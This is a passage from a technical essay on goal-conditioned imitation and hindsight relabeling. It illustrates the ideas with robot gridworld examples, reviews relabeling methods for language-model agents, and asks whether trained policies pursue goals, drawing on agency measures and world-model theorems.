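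Using a state as the goal doesn't stop a policy from imitating actions that succeeded by luck. In the river example, the goal was a state on the far side, and the policy still learned to take the bridge. Paster and colleagues point out more generally that final states often depend on random events, just as returns do.

Luck can still affect a return more than a final position, because the robot can't recover lost reward. Suppose it is on the wet floor at (4,3) with four steps left, and it drives east every time. It ends in the eastern column with probability 1 − 0.2⁴ = 99.84%, because only one of the four moves has to work. To earn the maximum return of 4, its first move has to work, which happens 80% of the time. Commanding the final position is more reliable here because it leaves time for corrections. A state goal with no steps to spare would be just as fragile as the return.

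### Raising the bar for success

Conditioning on success requires a yes-or-no criterion, but a return is a number. A common solution is to count a trip as a success if its return exceeds a threshold. Russo compares this with a labeling rule that preserves the original objective. The rule scales all returns to lie between 0 and 1 and labels each trip a success with probability equal to its scaled return, so a scaled return of 0.7 counts as a success 70% of the time. The success rate then equals the average scaled return, so Russo's guarantee that conditioning can't make the policy worse applies to the return itself.

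A threshold rewards something slightly different. Russo proves that at each state

improvement with the threshold / improvement with the faithful label = √(I_threshold / I_faithful) × correlation

Here improvement means the average true advantage of the new policy's actions, and I is the action-influence under each label. The correlation is between the actions' advantages under the two labels, weighted by how often the recorded agent took each action. A higher threshold can help by separating good actions from mediocre ones more sharply, but it does harm once the actions that meet it most often are no longer the best on average.

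Russo's example has 100 slot-machine arms, which the recorded agent pulled equally often. Ninety-nine of them have an average reward of 0.5 but are erratic, with most of their rewards near 0 or 1. The last arm averages 0.9 and seldom strays far from it. Moderately high thresholds beat the faithful label by a wide margin, while very high ones make the policy worse than the recorded agent. We can reproduce this exactly if we simplify the example by giving the 99 erratic arms the same distribution, Beta(0.5, 0.5), while the good arm keeps Russo's Beta(18, 2):

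| What counts as a success | Share of pulls on the good arm | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| (Recorded agent) | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Faithful label | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Reward above 0.8 | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Reward above 0.95 | 1.7% | 0.507 |
| Reward above 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.501 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the improvement is 2.6 times as large as with the faithful label. The good arm clears 0.8 on 92% of pulls and an erratic arm on 30%. The label starts to favor the erratic arms at a threshold of about 0.97, and at 0.99 the figures are 1.5% and 6.4%. An operator who doesn't know the distributions has no obvious way to tell that 0.95 is safe and 0.99 isn't.

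### What a final state leaves out

A state goal can also fail to match what the operator wants, because it specifies only where the robot finishes. Suppose the robot has six steps to get from (1,3) to (5,3) on the dry floor, and someone has just painted (3,3). Of the 4,096 possible sequences of six moves, 37 end on the goal, and only 8 of those avoid the paint. A policy that exactly imitates random wandering uses all 37 equally often, so it reaches the goal every time but drives through the paint on 78% of its trips.

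We can fix this the same way we turned returns into states, by adding a flag to the state for whether the robot has touched the paint. The operator can then command "(5,3), with clean wheels", and the policy chooses only among the 8 clean routes. But every extra condition makes matching examples rarer. Here, 0.9% of random trips reach (5,3), and only 0.2% reach it with clean wheels. A more serious problem is that someone has to think of the side effect in advance, because relabeling can only use facts that were recorded.

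GCSL's objective also does not reward arriving early, unlike a shortest-path objective, which minimizes the expected number of steps. On a dry floor, a policy that arrives as early as possible and can stay there satisfies both objectives. When outcomes are random, the two can favor different routes. Suppose the robot has eight steps to get upstairs. The stairs always take six. A lift arrives with probability 1/2 at each step that the robot waits, and the ride takes two more steps. The lift takes four steps on average, so a shortest-path objective favors it. But the lift gets the robot there in time only 98.4% of the time, so GCSL's objective favors the stairs.

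Neither objective requires the robot to stay at the goal. In the framework of Štrupl and colleagues, events after the horizon reaches zero don't count. From (1,3), the robot can reach (3,3) in exactly two steps but can't stay there, because each of its four actions moves it off the square. A robot arm that swings through the target at full speed also satisfies a goal that specifies position but not velocity. An operator who wants the robot to stay can reward every step it spends on the goal, but that turns the goal back into a return.

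### Describing what happened

Words can easily express many of these requirements, as in "go to (5,3), avoid the paint and stay there", but they make relabeling harder. The achieved square can be read from the record, while an instruction has to be written by a person or a model that looks at the trajectory and describes something it satisfies. The description may be false, or it may be true but useless, like "do something", which every trajectory satisfies.

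*RELACE* (2026) avoids the problem by using the agent's final observation as the goal. In a text-based household game and a simulated online shop, the hindsight prompt gives that observation word for word as the state to reach. The method then uses the probability of the recorded actions under this prompt to estimate how much each one contributed. Such a label can't misdescribe the outcome, but it omits the same things as any other state goal.

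For robots that follow written instructions, *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the original instruction with one that matches what the robot accomplished. This can provide a training signal even when the robot made no progress on its assigned task. However, the method first has to infer what the robot did.

Computer programs are a convenient intermediate case. A program that doubles a number when it should have squared it is a correct example of doubling, and we can check this by running it. Hu, Van Durme and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting*, credit Butt and colleagues with using HER in 2024 to make language models better at writing code. They also mention that Murty and colleagues generated descriptions of agents' trajectories the same year.

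### Relabeling a single response

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. Russo treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The dynamics are then deterministic, because appending a given token to a given text always produces the same result. If success depends only on the finished text, the deterministic guarantee applies, and a model that exactly imitated its own successful responses would always succeed. If an inconsistent human rater judges success, the guarantee no longer applies, because the same text could pass or fail by chance.

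*Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) applies relabeling to instructions that combine a task with several constraints, such as a length limit and a required format. Models often satisfy only some of the constraints. The method, hindsight instruction replay (HiR), deletes the missed constraints from the instruction, so the response fully satisfies the simpler instruction that remains. Fixed rules check constraints such as length, and a second language model judges those that depend on meaning, such as style.

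For each instruction, the model writes six responses, and HiR selects two failures, relabeling each with a shortened instruction that omits the constraints it missed. Early in training, HiR favors responses the model was less certain about, and later those that satisfied more of the constraints. The model then trains by reinforcement learning on each selected response under both instructions, with a reward of 1 for the shortened one and 0 for the original. HiR therefore keeps the missed goal, as HER does, and the model can learn from the contrast which constraint it missed.

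The researchers trained three small models on 16,000 instructions. The table gives the percentage of prompts in IFEval, a test of instruction following, on which each model satisfied every constraint:

| Model | Before training | Reward for the share of constraints met | HiR with failures chosen at random | HiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 71.2 | 79.1 | 79.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6 | 77.3 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
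| Qwen3-4B | 83.4 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 86.3 |

The gain over the ordinary reward was smallest for Qwen3-4B, the strongest model at the start. On that model, relabeling failures at random did slightly worse than the ordinary reward. We should expect this if relabeling mainly makes up for a shortage of successes. HiR led on nearly all of the seven benchmarks, but the same judge model scored responses in training and evaluation, so some of the improvement on constraints about meaning may reflect that model's scoring biases.

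### Agents that use tools

The effect of an action on a tool, website or user is less predictable than the effect of adding a token to a text, so the problem in the bridge example returns. Suppose a shopping agent usually looks for a lamp by opening product pages at random, although the search box always works. Relabeling turns each guess into an example of how to find whatever was on the page, so the lucky guesses become examples of how to find the lamp. Every label is true, so checking the labels wouldn't reveal the problem.

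*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) applies relabeling to failed runs on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites such as shops and forums. In a typical failure, the agent compares seven suppliers correctly but picks one just above the price limit. Ding chose GPT-3.5-turbo because it was weak, and it produced 3,000 failed runs on 612 training tasks. The method discards runs with serious reasoning errors and lists what each remaining run achieved. One language model then writes a matching instruction, and a different one must confirm that the run satisfies it.

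The method trains a new model to imitate the relabeled runs. It also trains the model on preference pairs, in which the same run counts as better under its new instruction than under its original one. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 held-out tasks:

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Failures with their original instructions | 13.9% |
| 500 successful runs only | 17.8% |
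| Full method, but with random instructions | 20.4% |
| Full method without the confidence filter | 22.3% |
| Full method without preference pairs | 24.0% |
| Full method | 26.5% |

Accurate descriptions clearly help. Human annotators judged 2.9% of the accepted labels wrong with the full method and 15% without the confidence filter. But even random instructions worked better than training on successes alone, presumably because the failed runs contain many examples of how to operate the websites. Correct labels therefore account for about 6 of the 8.7 points gained over successes alone. The preference pairs added 2.5 points, further evidence that keeping the missed goal helps.

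Relabeling helped most with runs that were incomplete or broke a constraint, and least with runs that failed because of a tool error. When the trained model collected new failures for two more rounds, its success rose only to 27.9% and then 28.2%. The share of failures that the method could relabel fell from 71.5% to 66%. Better agents seem to produce fewer failures that are easy to relabel, so the gains may be smaller for models much stronger than these.

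Running the agent again on the relabeled task would expose some lucky successes. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) reruns relabeled tasks as part of building a store of written advice for agents, and notes that the agent may not repeat its original trajectory. The paper treats this variation as a source of new material rather than a test of whether the first run depended on luck.

Hu and colleagues' method, ECHO, changes the trajectory as well as the goal. After a failed run, GPT-4o proposes other goals that the agent could have reached and writes a short plan for each, which the agent keeps in its notes without any training. In one run on a grid of four rooms, the agent failed to pick up a grey key but passed within sight of a grey star, and ECHO wrote a plan for fetching the star. The plan is a prediction, since the agent never fetched the star. Hu and colleagues tested 40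 such plans, and the agent reached the goal with 34. Two of the failures came from impossible steps in the plan, and in the other four the agent didn't follow the plan.

On the grid, ECHO's average reward was 80% higher than that of a basic agent without notes and 42% higher than that of the next best method. When the agent had to answer 248 questions by consulting simulated colleagues, ECHO still beat the basic agent but was 4.6% less accurate than Reflexion, which only writes down what went wrong. Stored plans suit the grid better, probably because the agent had to fetch one of the same four objects 16 times, always from the same starting positions, while each question came up only once.

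## Whether the trained policy behaves like an agent

The case for saying that the policy pursues goals has four premises:

1. The policy reaches commanded goals reliably.
2. It changes its actions when the goal changes.
3. It corrects its course after a disturbance.
4. If a system does these things over a wide range of states and goals, it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals.

The first three are tests from the opening section. The remaining test, which uses new pairs of state and goal, helps determine how wide the range is.

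### Arriving, and following the command

The first premise holds for exact imitation on a dry floor, for every goal the record covers. It fails when recorded trips succeeded by luck, because the policy copies the actions but, in Russo's words, "cannot re-create the luck". Even on the dry floor, an exact imitator gets its competence from the record, since it reaches only places the recorded robot had already reached. But it succeeds every time at trips the recorded robot made only occasionally.

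A tic-tac-toe experiment gives some evidence for the second premise. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games. They had it play against an opponent that moved at random, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. When the model only predicted the next move, it scored 0.57 going first and 0.33 going second. Conditioning the same network on winning raised those scores to 0.71 and 0.62.

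I think following a command isn't enough for goal pursuit. A lift also goes to whichever floor we press, and nobody thinks it wants to get there. This doesn't defeat the argument, which doesn't rest on command-following alone. It also depends heavily on the third premise, because a lift that someone jammed between floors would stay there.

### Correcting course

Suppose the robot has six steps to get from (1,3) to (5,3) on the dry floor. After it moves east twice, someone lifts it from (3,3) to (3,5). It now has four steps left and is four moves from the goal. About 2% of random trips from (3,5) are at (5,3) after four steps, and all of them went east twice and south twice. An exact imitator therefore does the same and arrives on time, even though nobody lifted the robot during training.

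We can also measure how much the feedback helps. Take a policy that imitates random wandering on the dry floor, and use it on the wet floor, where the wheels spin one time in five. The robot has three steps to get from (1,1) to (3,1):

| What the robot does on the wet floor | Success |
|---|---|
| Replays a successful dry-floor trip, move by move | 64% |
| Follows the policy trained on the dry floor | 74% |
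| Follows the policy trained on the wet floor | 64% |
| Follows the best possible policy | 90% |

The policy beats the replay because it sometimes has a spare step when the wheels spin. It also beats the policy trained on the wet floor, which learned from some lucky trips. So a policy can cope with a mild change in the dynamics without having learned anything about it.

The policy fails under a more serious change, such as two swapped wires that make the command "east" drive the robot west. If it has learned to go east whenever the goal lies further east, it will drive to the western wall and stay there. It receives its true position at every step but still makes the wrong correction each time. A frozen policy that sees only the current state and the goal can respond to feedback on its state, but it can't adapt to new dynamics.

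Lynch and colleagues tested the first ability in their disturbance experiment, where they moved a robot's gripper before each run. Douglas and colleagues tested something closer to the second with a simulated padlock. The lock has 15 switches, and each move flips one. Ten bits of the code never change, while the other five are random in every game. The recorded players always knew the whole code, so they never had to recover from a wrong guess.

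A model trained on these games opened the lock 16.3% of the time, compared with 0.05% for a model trained on random play. But after its own guesses, it predicted that the lock was about to open, as the lock always had for players who knew the code. Further training on the model's own games, including the failures, reduced the KL divergence between its predictions and the true chance of opening from 1.39 to 0.18. Success barely changed, at 17.1%. The extra training mostly corrected the model's predictions, and it still had to search for the code.

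One could reply that people also steer the wrong way at first if someone reverses the controls. They recover because they keep learning, and so does GCSL's training loop. After the wires are swapped, a robot sent from (3,3) to (2,3) chooses "west" but arrives at (4,3). Relabeling turns this into a correct example of how to reach (4,3) under the new wiring, without the loop having to detect the change.

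GCSL may take a long time to switch, though, because it keeps its old data. If that data holds 10,000 examples of reaching (4,3) by going "east", "west" becomes the more probable action only after 10,000 new examples. A version that discards old data would switch sooner, but Ghosh and colleagues found that it learned more slowly when the environment stayed the same.

### Three accounts of agency

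Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what makes it useful to describe something as pursuing a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* as the view that we are justified in ascribing goals and other mental states to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior.

On this account, it doesn't matter that the policy is frozen. If we know that the robot on the dry floor has the command (5,3) and enough time, we can predict where it will end up without knowing anything about its network or training data. The stance predicts individual moves less well. In the corridor, with 100 steps left and the goal two squares to the right, the policy goes right only 51% of the time. At the river, we would expect a robot that wants to cross to take the safe detour, but the policy takes the bridge 82%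 of the time.

The stance can also mislead us about the training loop. If we describe GCSL as trying to produce a policy that reaches its goals, we will expect each round to improve the policy. But in the example with X and Y, one round made the best policy worse. We would have predicted this by describing GCSL as copying the actions that preceded each outcome.

### Would it act differently in a different world?

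*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter test. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The paper contrasts this with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

The test can be made precise using causal models with two kinds of variables. Some describe what happens on one occasion, such as which way a mouse goes. Others, called *mechanisms*, describe the rules behind those events, such as how often the mouse slips on ice or where the cheese usually is. The experimenter changes a mechanism, lets the system learn about the change, and checks whether its decision rule changes too. For example, if the cheese was usually on the right but is now usually on the left, a mouse that learns this will start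 going left.

A thermostat by itself fails the test because it would behave the same way if someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room. The thermostat together with its design process passes, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning and conclude that the training process is an agent, but the learned policy generally isn't, because it no longer adapts after training.

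A frozen policy still fails the test when it takes a goal as input. If we change the command from (5,3) to (1,3), the robot turns around, but its rule for converting commands into moves stays the same. That rule should change when the wires are swapped, but it doesn't.

GCSL's loop passes the wire test easily. If we had swapped the wires before training began, every relabeled example would reflect the new wiring. Even a single round of imitation would then produce a correct policy, using data collected after the swap from a robot acting randomly.

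A lopsided record makes the result less clear. Suppose the recorded robot takes the bridge on 90% of its trips, and compare two worlds:

- If the bridge works half the time and the detour always works, the trained policy takes the bridge 82% of the time.
- If the bridge always works and the detour works half the time, it takes the bridge 95% of the time.

The policy shifts in the right direction, but only slightly. If the robot always takes the most probable action, it takes the bridge in both worlds, so it responds no more than the rock does. (Repeated rounds of conditioning on the same goal, with sampled actions, would find the right route in each world.) The proofs by Kenton and colleagues assume that agents choose optimally, so they don't directly cover a process that adapts this weakly.

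One objection to this test is that it makes agency depend on where we draw the boundary around the system. Kenton and colleagues accept this and consider it an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. This seems correct for a GCSL policy, whose moves suit the floor because it was trained there.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a number, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). It compares a policy's actions with what we would expect from systems pursuing a certain goal with varying competence. The calculation has three steps:

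1. Choose a utility function, such as 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. For each achievable level of expected utility, find the most random policy that achieves it.
2. Choose whichever of these policies best predicts the observed actions, as measured by the average log-probability it gives them.
3. Subtract the average log-probability that uniform guessing would give.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right and sees where the cheese is. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

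On the dry floor, MEG has a simple connection to imitation. If the recorded robot wandered at random, exact imitation makes every successful sequence of moves equally likely. That is also the most random policy that always succeeds, so it is the model MEG uses for a perfectly competent agent. The score then works out to

MEG = −ln(probability that a random robot reaches the goal)

This is ln 16 = 2.77 for the two-step trip from (3,3) to (5,3), and ln(4,096/37) = 4.71 for the six-step trip from (1,3) to (5,3), where 37 of 4,096 sequences succeed. Reaching a goal is stronger evidence that the policy is pursuing it when the goal is harder to reach by accident.

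MacDermott and colleagues found the same pattern on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top and a wind that pushes the agent upward 30% of the time. As they widened the goal from one square to four, the optimal policy's score for the true goal fell, but its best score over many possible utility functions stayed high. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked strongly directed at those squares in particular. In another experiment, the policy's score fell toward zero as they replaced more of its actions with random ones.

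Conditioning on success can produce a policy that looks directed away from success, as in the river example. The policy takes the bridge, the worse route, 82% of the time. It succeeds 59% of the time, while choosing between the routes at random would succeed 75% of the time. Yet it scores 0.22 for reaching the far side, slightly more than the mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, because MEG is as high for systematically avoiding an outcome as for pursuing it. The score is misleading without a sign, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest making it negative for policies that do worse than random, which would make this one −0.22.

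Unlike the test by Kenton and colleagues, MEG can give a frozen policy a high score. To score the training loop, we would treat its choice of policy as the decision and success at commanded goals as the utility. A training round that replaces a good policy with a worse one would lower the loop's score.

One objection to the fourth premise is that usefulness is too easy to establish, because with a free choice of utility function we can describe any fixed behavior as maximizing something. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it produces wouldn't be very informative. They avoid the problem by restricting the utility function to other variables, such as the states the policy reaches. The score then depends on the choice of variables, and a low score may only mean that we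 left out the right one.

MEG also measures behavior only in the situations the policy normally encounters. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and then visit different places. "Measuring Goal-Directedness" suggests that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from spurious ones that merely fit the usual behavior. A GCSL policy on the dry floor shows why we need both approaches. It gets a high MEG score but still drives into the wall when someone swaps the wires.

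### When a policy must contain a world model

One can also defend the fourth premise by arguing that a policy can't be good at many goals without knowing how its environment works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this claim. The theorem gives a procedure for extracting a world model, meaning an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, using only the choices the policy makes when given different goals.

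The theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state, that there are finitely many states and at least two actions, that the transition probabilities never change, and that every state is reachable from every other. The agent's policy is deterministic. Its goals can be sequences of sub-goals, such as "reach A, then B", or alternatives, such as "do this sequence or that one". The *depth* n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed with at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible probability. If P is the true probability of a transition, the extracted estimate satisfies

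|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The probability P of a successful move on the wet floor is 0.8. An agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 11 gives an estimate of P within 0.19 of the true value. With n = 101, the estimate is within 0.06.

The proof has the agent choose between two bets. Suppose the robot has to return to (1,1) and try to go east ten times, and must choose whether to aim for at most r successful moves or more than r. If each move works with probability 0.8, more than seven successes is the better bet, at 68%, but more than eight is the worse one, at 38%. The best agent therefore switches bets as r goes from 7 to 8, and we can infer from the switching point that the probability is about 0.8. Greater depth allows more trials, which give a more precise estimate.

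This doesn't apply to a policy that performs well only on short or familiar goals. With n = 1, the denominator is zero and the bound is useless. Richens and colleagues also prove that for goals the agent must reach with its next move, even an optimal policy may reveal nothing about the probabilities. To go from (3,3) to (4,3) in one step, the robot should go east whether that move works 80% of the time or 30%.

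Ordinary GCSL goals have a depth of one because each is a single state, but that state may be many steps away, so the second theorem doesn't cover them either. Doing well on familiar goals isn't enough, because a lookup table of recorded trajectories can do that and still fail on all other goals, including the bets in the proof. The policy needs low regret on those bets, though not on every possible goal.

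In practice, low average regret may be enough to recover an environment's transition probabilities, at least when the environment is small. Richens and colleagues trained agents on random trajectories from an environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing, but a simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

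An imitator that samples its actions can also reveal something about the dynamics, even if it solves no bets. With three steps to get from (1,1) to (3,1), a policy that imitates random wandering goes east first 50% of the time if it learned on the dry floor and 61% of the time if it learned on the wet one. Someone who knew that the recorded robot had wandered at random could learn about the slipping from how often the policy goes east first.

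Even when the theorem applies, it shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not that it uses the model to plan. Nor does it say that the agent could adapt to a new environment. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals, because an agent may also need to know which parts of the environment cause which. That fits the difference between giving the robot a new goal and swapping its wires. (The theorem requires full observation, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) takes up the case where the agent can't see everything.)

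### A policy that doesn't count on itself

Douglas and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a model conditioned on success plans like an agent. An agent takes its own later actions into account when it plans. Such a model instead chooses its first action based on how the recorded players usually continued, even though it won't continue that way itself. The researchers call this mismatch *predictor-policy incoherence*.

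The example is a game of three rounds, in each of which the player picks a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win, so picking them is the best strategy. If the first card is a heart, the player wins half the time, whatever the next two cards are. Any other sequence loses.

Suppose the recorded players chose at random. Those who started with a diamond won only a quarter of the time, because most of them picked a heart later, while those who started with a heart won half the time. Among the winners, one in three started with a diamond. A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with a diamond a third of the time and wins two-thirds of its games. But once it has picked a diamond, it always picks two more, since every winner who started that way did. It therefore wins every game it starts with a diamond, but it makes its first pick as if a diamond start won only a quarter of the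 time.

The Q-values in the Bayes formula already depend on this assumption. The card game adds a case where the assumption discourages plans that need several good moves in a row.

The mismatch does not hurt performance in a deterministic environment. If the game is changed so that a player who starts with a heart wins exactly when the second card is also a heart, random players still win half the time after a heart, and the model still starts with a diamond only a third of the time. But the model now wins every game, because after a heart it always picks another heart. Underestimating one route is harmless if the other routes also work reliably, but it matters when the route the model takes more often depends on luck.

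### Whether further training fixes this

Douglas and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the model starts with some chance of taking every action and keeps imitating its own successes at one goal. Brun and Sun later proved a very similar result. In the second round of training on the card game, the model learns from players who always follow a diamond with two more diamonds, so starting with a diamond gets full credit.

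GCSL also retrains on its own behavior, but it differs from this procedure in several ways that matter here. It keeps old data, collects new data by always taking the most probable action after an initial random phase, and pools trips made under different commands. We can work out the effect of each difference separately. In the table, each round collects the same number of games, and the figures are how often the model starts with a diamond when commanded to win:

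| Training loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates only its newest successes | 33% | 50% | 67% | 100% |
| Keeps all its old data | 33% | 44% | 51% | 100% |
| Always takes the most probable action | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Half the games command it to lose | 33% | 38% | 41% | 45% |

The first loop reaches 99% in nine rounds. Keeping the old data doesn't change the limit, but because the random players' games stay in the record, the model would need thousands of rounds to reach 99%. Taking the most probable action is worse, because the model then always starts with a heart. It never collects games in which it follows through on a diamond, so its win rate stays at 50%.

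The last row matters most for GCSL, which trains one policy for many goals. When half the commands are to lose, many games that start with a diamond end in a deliberate loss, which makes a diamond look like a poor start for winning. The model improves, but stops once it starts with a diamond about 45% of the time and wins about 73% of its games. GCSL therefore no longer assumes that later moves will be random, but it assumes instead that they may serve some other command.

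The experiment with tic-tac-toe gives partial support for the theory. Douglas and colleagues collected 10,000 games from the model conditioned on winning, trained it on them, and repeated the process. They ran the whole experiment four times and report averages:

| Model conditioned on winning | Score going first | Score going second |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.68 |
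| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The scores improved, even when the model went second, although the new training data contained no such games. But the measured divergence between the conditioned and unconditioned models didn't fall steadily. When the model went first, the divergence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. The theory predicts a decrease only in the limit, so this doesn't contradict it, but the experiment doesn't establish that less incoherence caused the better play. The model may have benefited from seeing more games like the ones it had to play.

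### Where the goal comes from

Even if all four premises hold for a policy, it would be a mistake to conclude that the policy has a goal of its own. The goal is an input, and when the input changes, the robot turns around. If the policy had its own goal, we would expect some of its behavior to stay the same across commands.

MEG can show the difference. Put the robot on (3,3) with one step left, and command it equally often to go to each of the four neighboring squares. Compare a policy that follows the command with one that always goes east:

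| Policy | MEG for any fixed preference among squares | MEG for reaching the commanded square |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the command | 0 | 1.39 |
| Always goes east | 1.39 | 0 |

MacDermott and colleagues point out that the goal-directedness of a system that takes instructions can be fully measured only if the utility function can depend on the instruction. Otherwise, a policy that follows commands looks random, while one that always goes east looks as if it has its own goal. The second policy may only have a learned bias, like the policy that Zhang and colleagues made worse by training it to go right.

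The obedient policy is more simply described as a rule, learned in training, that turns squares and commands into moves and works on the floor where it was learned. A defender of the argument could say that the policy does have a goal of its own, which is to reach whatever square the operator commands, and its behavior on the grid fits that description perfectly. But if the frozen policy had this goal, we would expect it to change its moves once it had seen that "east" takes it west, and a policy without memory can't do this.

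The same reasoning applies to prediction training more broadly. If a model succeeds when we condition it on success, that is evidence that it can achieve the outcomes we can specify. It is little evidence of what the model would pursue without that conditioning, because the unconditioned model predicts whatever the recorded agents usually did.

Such models could still acquire goals. Some records come from people pursuing their own aims, and a model could learn behavior that persists whatever the command is. The GR00T policies that completed some other task when their instructions were impossible may be an example, though habit explains that result at least as well. To tell a goal from a habit, we could block the usual way of completing the unrequested task and see whether the robot finds another way.
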